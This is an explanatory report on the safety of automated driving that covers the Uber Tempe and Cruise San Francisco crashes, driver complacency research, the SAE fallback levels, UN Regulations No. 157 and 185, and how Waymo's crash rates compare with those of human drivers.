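When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Braking that hard couldn't prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown.

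Removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking for those 1.2 seconds within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted. Earlier recognition would have helped far more. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

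### What the design left to the operator

Uber intended its system to drive the whole route by itself, and the NTSB describes it as designed for SAE Level 4 automation. During testing, however, the operator alone was responsible for several safety duties.

| Duty | Why it fell to the operator |
|---|---|
| Anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk | The software did not expect them to |
| Recognise an emergency within the one-second pause | The software gave no alert |
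| Brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact | The software was not designed to do so |
| Stop testing in heavy rain or snow | The software restricted the car only to mapped routes |
| Note unusual events on a tablet | Uber had removed the second operator |

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

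Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a test by Thatcham Research, an independent British car-testing organisation, supports it. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had tested on public roads without resolving the conflict between its own system and Volvo's. After the crash, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together.

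Until autumn 2017, Uber had two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. This change let it run more cars. The NTSB notes that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator lost that safeguard and had a new reason to look away from the road.

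### The operator's attention

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

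An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The streetlights lit the woman's path, and in a later test a police officer driving the car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. That was only one response, and not in an emergency, but it shows that an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash could achieve little.

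Her attention record also gives a rough idea of how far an operator's real miss rate can rise above the assumed one. Suppose the designer expected her to miss 1% of dangerous errors, but she missed every error that occurred while she was looking down. She would then miss 34%, and the software would have to make dangerous errors 34 times less often to keep harm at the planned level. Her true miss rate could be lower, because a brief look down need not cause a miss, or higher, because people can look at a hazard and still react too late.

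The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the operator had broken a clear ban on phones. Uber's records suggest that the problem extended beyond one employee's misconduct to supervision in general. The company had caught 18 operators breaking the same ban in the previous year, even though it rarely checked the in-car video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video.

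Uber's safety management did little to make up for this. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that role. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

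### Why a better machine can have a worse supervisor

Automation complacency is a person's failure to monitor an automated system adequately. According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times herself. Uneventful laps would have given her little reason to expect the next one to be different.

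This undermines any calculation that treats the machine's error rate and the supervisor's catch rate as independent. Suppose engineers make the software ten times more reliable, and the operator relaxes so much that she catches 90% of its errors instead of 99%. She now misses 10% of errors instead of 1%, which cancels out the tenfold drop in errors and leaves the rate of harm unchanged.

Psychologists have tested whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Single experiments are generally too small to settle the question, but a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that it does. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

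Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A system is more automated if it does more of a given step or also takes over later steps, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The analysts ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how well that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means results always improved with more automation, and −1 means they always got worse.

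| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed. The contrast was sharper in experiments where the more automated version began to recommend or choose actions, with correlations of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. Uber's car was far past that point, since it chose and carried out every action itself.

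These correlations show the direction of a trend but not its size, so they can't give a catch rate. Most participants were students, who may respond differently from professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the pattern on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not worsen their performance when something failed, and their awareness of the situation improved. The expected reduction in workload did not appear.

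Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed while the procedure system kept working, and a system that still works might well make a fault easier to manage. In the awareness test, crews had to say which readings mattered, not what those readings currently were. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The crews' ratings of feeling "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.

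The objection about the valve matters most for Tempe. The nuclear study shows how crews cope when the plant fails but their automation keeps working. Uber's operator had to notice that the automation itself was wrong, which is closer to the laboratory experiments. But the simulator results are a reason not to assume that automation always reduces attention. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe also studied a complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can reliably predict performance in complex work from such data, which suggests testing each design with the people who will supervise it.

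Research on ordinary drivers is mixed too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, while others did not. Findings also differ on whether partial automation changes drivers' mental workload.

### Hands-free driving in ordinary cars

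Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks of training and a camera pointed at her. Owners of cars with partial automation have the same supervisory job without that training. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, steers and controls speed. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but they must keep watching the road.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the stationary car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and killed the drivers of both. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

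The car's touchscreen distracted the San Antonio driver. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that both relied too much on the automation. In each case, the driver of a car just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles, so the hazard was visible to someone who was watching. The driver who swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

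A camera in the Ford tracked where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer. If such a system sounded an alert after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looked down for four seconds and up for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away without hearing it. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 440 feet during each look down. The camera also couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

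Automatic emergency braking was an unreliable backup. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' systems probably could not handle stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speed, and Ford let drivers switch the braking off. A recent federal standard covers such situations.

The NTSB has called for federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding. NHTSA's defects office has opened an investigation, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. A standard for driver monitoring would be close to an integrity requirement, because it would specify how well one of the car's own functions must work. The NTSB also wants cars to record more crash data, which would improve assurance, but neither this nor a monitoring standard would lower the risk target.

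Better data would help because existing crash reports can't show how often drivers catch errors. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they learn of crashes in different ways. Ford's data transmissions, for example, did not directly include whether an airbag had gone off. A company that reports few crashes may have a safer system, or it may hear about fewer of its crashes.

### Partial automation on a rising scale

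The maker of a Level 2 system such as BlueCruise can overestimate how well drivers will supervise it, which endangers people outside the car as well as the driver. The maker of a driverless car avoids this mistake if it assumes no supervision. Yet a simple scale that raises requirements with each autonomy level would set lower requirements for BlueCruise than for a driverless car, on the grounds that a driver is watching.

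Arizona's rules treated the presence of an operator as if it were supervision. An order from the governor, issued less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber submitted no statement. The state had no process for checking the statements anyway.

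The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every company to submit an application that includes a plan for handling inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a testing permit. It also asked NHTSA to make developers' safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. Only 16 developers had voluntarily submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. These assurance requirements would apply at a lower level of autonomy than Arizona's rule did.

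Partial automation doesn't need more reliable software than a driverless car doing the same job, since even an inattentive driver usually catches some errors. But it does need safeguards that its level of automation doesn't suggest, such as driver monitoring and a working emergency brake. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, limited driving to four hours per shift and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Most of these measures help operators keep catching errors, while the lower speed gives everyone more time to react and makes any impact less severe.

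### Combining high automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman offered a different response in 2020. He argued that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. On a scale like SAE's, by contrast, more automation means less human control.

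If he is right, automation does not have to remove the supervisor, and designers could keep the catch rate high as machines do more. The nuclear simulator results give this some support, because the crews' awareness improved with more automation.

The Tempe car is a difficult case for the proposal. It drove itself, and the operator could take over instantly by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob, so automation and human control were both nominally high. But an operator who isn't watching can make little use of that control, and the evidence on complacency suggests that automation can itself reduce attention.

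A defender of the proposal could answer that the operator's control was only nominal. The car did not alert her when it suppressed braking, and a better design might have shown her that the software kept reclassifying an object ahead. This is reasonable, but it makes the proposal harder to apply, because a designer would have to show that people can use their control in time. That matters less for a photographer, who can delete a bad picture and take another, than for Uber's operator, who had 1.2 seconds to react once the software had recognised the emergency.

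## Who brings a driverless car to a safe stop

Uber's operator had to notice for herself that the software was wrong. People in cars at SAE Level 3 and above don't have that duty, but someone or something must still act when the automation fails or the car leaves its operational design domain. SAE's standard J3016 assigns this fallback role to a person at Level 3 and to the car itself at Level 4.

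### The fallback at Levels 3 and 4

SAE calls the person at Level 3 a fallback-ready user. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines this person as someone qualified and able to drive, who must respond to the car's requests and to evident failures, which might include a burst tyre. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on such a person.

A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on self-driving safety, calls it a common misconception that Level 3 users should spot objects the system has missed. They can therefore help only if the car detects its own problem or the failure is obvious from the driver's seat. In Tempe, the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, so a Level 3 user relying on alerts could not have prevented the crash.

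In SAE International's (2016) Level 3 example, a feature for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle and prompts the user to take over. The user steers around the scene and drives on, so the car never needs a minimal risk condition. In its Level 4 example, a vehicle that works only in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

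A Level 3 car may also sometimes stop itself. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* describes a feature that can pull onto a clear hard shoulder but has no way to stop safely without one. This feature is still Level 3, because a Level 4 feature must reach a minimal risk condition in every situation within its domain that requires one.

This makes a safety function part of the definition of higher autonomy. A car that drives flawlessly but needs a person whenever a sensor fails cannot be Level 4, however rarely its sensors fail. The claim that safety is integral to autonomy no longer depends on whether someone included safety among the machine's goals, as it did under the ALFUS framework.

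The car's own stopping function also matters more at Level 4. Suppose users respond to 95% of a Level 3 car's requests to take over, and the car stops itself in the other 5% of cases. Without a user, the car has to stop itself every time, which is 20 times as often. To keep the harm from bad stops the same, each stop must be a twentieth as likely to go dangerously wrong. J3016 requires a Level 4 car to have the stopping function but does not require the function to be this much safer.

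### Regulation No. 157: a driver on standby

Carmakers have to meet more detailed requirements to sell a car that keeps its lane on a motorway without supervision. These are in *UN Regulation No. 157*, on automated lane keeping systems, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to this one.

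The original version took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h (81 mph) and added provisions on changing lanes, responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data, according to the same page.

The regulation sets out what the car must do before and after it asks for help:

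1. **Check that the driver is available.** The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a head movement or a touch on the controls, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning and, if the driver still doesn't react within 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over.
2. **Request a takeover.** The car must also do this when it detects a fault or approaches the end of the conditions it can handle. It has to make the warning more insistent within four seconds.
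3. **Wait, then stop.** The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a halt, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². This is the minimum risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start it immediately.

When the takeover request begins, the car must also suspend any content on its built-in displays that is unrelated to driving, as UNECE explains. A video on the driver's phone, like the programme that Uber's operator was streaming, would keep playing.

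The car has to drive competently throughout this sequence. At 60 km/h, it travels about 170 metres in ten seconds and another 35 while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres and then another 165, so a car with an unresponsive driver covers more than half a kilometre before it stops. A fault that affects its steering or vision during that time endangers everyone nearby, even though the car has already signalled the driver to take over.

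These rules are stricter than SAE's definition of Level 3, which doesn't require a car to be able to stop itself. They also address the main weakness in Tempe by requiring the car to check whether its human backup is available and to act if the backup fails. Of the three kinds of safety requirement, they are closest to an integrity requirement because they concern the car's own functions. But they specify when and how the car must stop without limiting how often the manoeuvre may fail.

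A car that stops in a motorway lane also becomes a hazard to other traffic, like the stationary cars that the two Fords using BlueCruise hit in Texas and Pennsylvania. Stopping there is safer than continuing with nobody in control, but it may be much more dangerous than stopping on the hard shoulder.

### Regulation No. 185: automated driving in general

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules cover systems that perform the entire driving task, with or without a person on standby.

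The forum held two votes because countries belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The forum adopted Regulation No. 185 under this agreement. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. They voted for a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries in the 1998 agreement must then start their own process for adopting some or all of the rules, but can decline if they give a reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

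Sources disagree about when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave a wait of roughly one month, but François Guichard, the secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. His date is more plausible because the UN has to notify the parties to the 1958 agreement, who can object or decide not to apply the regulation yet (United Nations, 2026). The same process took almost seven months for Regulation No. 157, from 24 June 2020 to 22 January 2021. On that timetable, Regulation No. 185 was adopted but not yet in force in early October 2026.

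| | Regulation No. 157 | Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Drives on motorway-type roads | Performs the whole driving task within its domain |
| Person on standby | Required | Required for some features only |
| Main approach | Detailed rules for the car's behaviour | Safety management, a safety case and reports from the road |
| Start date | 22 January 2021 | January 2027 (expected) |

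Regulation No. 185 relies on three main sources of assurance. One is a safety management system, the set of processes a manufacturer must have to find and control risks. UN News says that auditors must check these processes and that they must cover the automated driving system's whole life.

Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is safe. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules use this instead of a single pass mark. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible. For instance, a simulator that renders pedestrians too clearly would make the car's vision look better than it is.

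After launch, manufacturers must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so researchers are looking for other signs of danger. The European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes at a UN meeting in October 2026. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A fleet that starts following other cars too closely could therefore be flagged before anyone is hurt.

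Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The regulation therefore mainly raises the assurance requirement. It also sets a relative risk target, which is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply this comparison and doesn't favour any one method. A manufacturer could compare its cars with a model of an alert driver's reactions or with accident records, and the two might give different results.

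The regulation's rules for the fallback are less settled than its rules for evidence. The regulation calls the result of a fallback a mitigated risk condition. In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that automated features with a fallback user could meet a lower standard for this condition. SAE's replacement text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), required features with and without such a user to aim for a safe place to stop after leaving their domain. Days later, another proposal recommended omitting a related explanation because the drafting group had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature would differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the group would return to the question in its next phase of work.

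Several governments want the new regulation to include steps that Regulation No. 157 already contains. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed that a car should suspend films and similar activities as soon as a handover begins. If the user isn't suitably engaged when time runs out, the car would have to cancel the handover and carry out its own fallback. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in the new regulation had no provisions for assessing them. It also listed open questions about how to judge the risk of a mitigated risk condition, which a car might need to enter because of a collision, for example.

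### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. She was seriously injured but survived.

Koopman (2024) analyses the crash using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes in an 86-page report, which Cruise released with redactions. Neither firm was independent in the way the NTSB was in Tempe. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

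A human-driven car in the next lane, about one car length ahead of the robotaxi, first hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until then, the robotaxi had detected, classified and tracked her accurately, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, and she then fell out of view of its laser-based object detection, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports an impact speed of 18.6 mph.

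The robotaxi stopped after the collision. According to Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, it then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath, heading for the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. If it had stayed stopped, the case would be about an almost unavoidable collision.

Exponent traced this to three errors, which CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists. The robotaxi didn't detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. As a result, it kept driving instead of making an emergency stop. Unlike the software in Tempe, which had failed to recognise a pedestrian as such, the robotaxi's software had recognised the woman but lost track of her when it needed to know where she was.

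A remote supervisor probably could not have prevented the dragging, so the car had to make the right decision by itself. At 7.7 mph, a car travels 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even if the robotaxi took twice as long because it was speeding up and slowing down, a supervisor would have had about four seconds to see the problem, understand it and send a command.

### When pulling over is the wrong choice

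Pulling over is often a sensible fallback. A robotaxi with a flat tyre shouldn't stay in the middle of the road, where another driver might hit it or a fire engine might need to pass. After a collision, however, the car has to check whether someone is under or pressed against it before moving.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that someone is trapped, *D* the chance that moving would seriously injure a trapped person, and *S* the chance that staying in the lane would lead to a serious injury. Pulling over is safer only if

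*q* × *D* < *S*

Suppose, for illustration, that staying put leads to a serious injury once in 10,000 stops, and that moving seriously injures half of the people trapped under the car. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 5,000. The chance is far lower than that after a flat tyre, but far higher after the car has hit a pedestrian and lost sight of her, so in that case it should stay where it is.

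Cruise adopted a similar rule after the crash. In November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. Staying stationary was therefore the safer fallback, and it required the car to do less, although the car still had to recognise what kind of collision had happened.

### What the regulators learned, and when

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Smith notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its later 30-day report to NHTSA.

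As a result, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, began proceedings that required Cruise to justify its conduct. In January 2024, a judge ordered the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request for approval of a settlement, according to Cruise's filing.

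The suspension shows a limit of relying on a manufacturer's own reports for safety assurance. A regulator who hears only that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian after another car threw her into its path would reasonably put most of the blame on the other driver. Learning that the robotaxi then moved again changes that conclusion, because it reveals a fault that every car with the same software could share. Regulation No. 185 would help by requiring vehicles to record safety-relevant data for oversight, provided regulators obtain the whole recording and not just the first few seconds.

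In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on topics that new voluntary guidance on automated driving might cover, including behaviour after a crash, remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders. It plans to accept comments until July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely to appear soon.

### How well a fallback must work

The robotaxi had the function that distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3. It responded to a problem without human help and tried to reach a stable stop away from traffic, but it injured someone in doing so. A fallback alone therefore does not make a car safe, and the integral claim needs a standard for how well the fallback works.

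SAE levels follow design intent, so a Level 4 car that drags a pedestrian is still Level 4, even if it hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. Excluding it from Level 4 would save the claim but make the level useless to regulators, who have to decide in advance how many dangerous stops are acceptable. If one dangerous stop disqualified a design, nobody could know that a car was Level 4 until it had retired without an accident.

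Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis needs one fallback stop a year, and the regulator accepts one dangerous stop a year across the fleet. The chance that a stop is dangerous must then be at most 1 in 10,000, which would be at the strict end of SIL 3 for a rarely used function. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 30,000 stops without a dangerous one, which would take about three years.

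A car with that record could still have a fault like Cruise's. If 1 in 1,000 fallbacks follows a collision with a person, 30,000 stops would include about 30 such collisions. Thirty successes would show with 95% confidence only that the car handles at least about 90% of them safely. The other 29,970 stops, after flat tyres, sensor faults and sudden downpours, would provide almost no evidence of whether it checks for someone underneath.

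A useful performance standard would set separate limits for different triggers, with the strictest where a wrong move by the car could kill someone. Operators can't wait for enough real collisions to test those limits, so they would have to stage collisions with dummies and in simulation, varying where the struck person lands and which sensors can still detect them.

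## Waymo's record and how much safer a driverless car must be

When the mower's owner goes indoors, the limit on the machine's own errors becomes stricter, but the risk target stays the same. Many people think the target should also become stricter, requiring a driverless car to hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving vehicles should "be held to a higher standard". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven enough miles without human drivers for us to compare some possible standards with real crashes.

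### Average, careful or several times safer

The loosest common target is that a driverless car should cause no more harm per mile than the average human driver. This resembles the GAMAB rule for trains. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a car could meet this target and still drive worse than most sober, attentive people.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a stricter target. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 uses a similar comparison. British law already makes it an offence to drive worse than a competent and careful driver would, so the Act's standard for automated vehicles is roughly the existing legal standard for human drivers. Human drivers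 often fall short of that standard, and the average crash rate includes the crashes that result.

A third option is to require driverless cars to be several times safer than the average driver. Surveys suggest that many people want this.

Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers do a tenth of all driving but have half of all crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, of the average rate. A driverless car would need 44% fewer crashes than average to match these careful drivers, and 80% fewer to be five times safer than average.

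A careful driver's crash rate is harder to measure than an average driver's because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo compares its software with a model of a careful driver in individual traffic situations, but says the missing mileage data make it difficult to calculate a crash rate. UN Regulation No. 157 also includes a model of a careful driver. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, caution that real drivers differ greatly by age, experience and country.

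### Waymo's crashes on city streets

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own research team, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison listed on the company's safety page. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

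On its website, Waymo applies the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
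| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including others | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, although they happen about half as often per mile as among human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type becomes a smaller share of all crashes when its rate falls by more than the total rate. Waymo avoids nearly all intersection crashes, so rear-end crashes make up a larger share of those that remain.

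Waymo had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's fleet with a human benchmark that counted each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

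Waymo's researchers also adjust the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This correction is uncertain, since it comes from national data and reporting may vary by city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it. The figures for serious injuries don't include this correction.

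### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar result by another method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. This removed the scrapes that robotaxi companies had to report but most drivers would ignore.

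They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

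Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. This explains some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it. Counting injuries of unknown severity, Waymo had 21 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 85, a reduction of 75%. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, Waymo would have had about 29, still 66% fewer than human drivers.

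Slower roads may matter more. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't tell how much of Waymo's advantage came from driving on slower roads.

The results also apply only to Waymo, because other American robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data. Even for Waymo, researchers rely on figures the company provides voluntarily. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

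### Recalls, school buses and a freeway ban

Waymo has repeatedly recalled its cars for mistakes that most attentive drivers would avoid. For these cars, a recall usually means a software update.

| Date | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recall of 1,212 cars | Hit gates, chains and similar obstacles |
| December 2025 | Recall of about 3,000 cars | Passed stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars | Failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps |
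| November 2026 | California bans Waymo from freeways | Entered construction zones again |

The collisions in the May 2025 recall injured nobody. But NHTSA had found that some of the crashes it was investigating involved clearly visible objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

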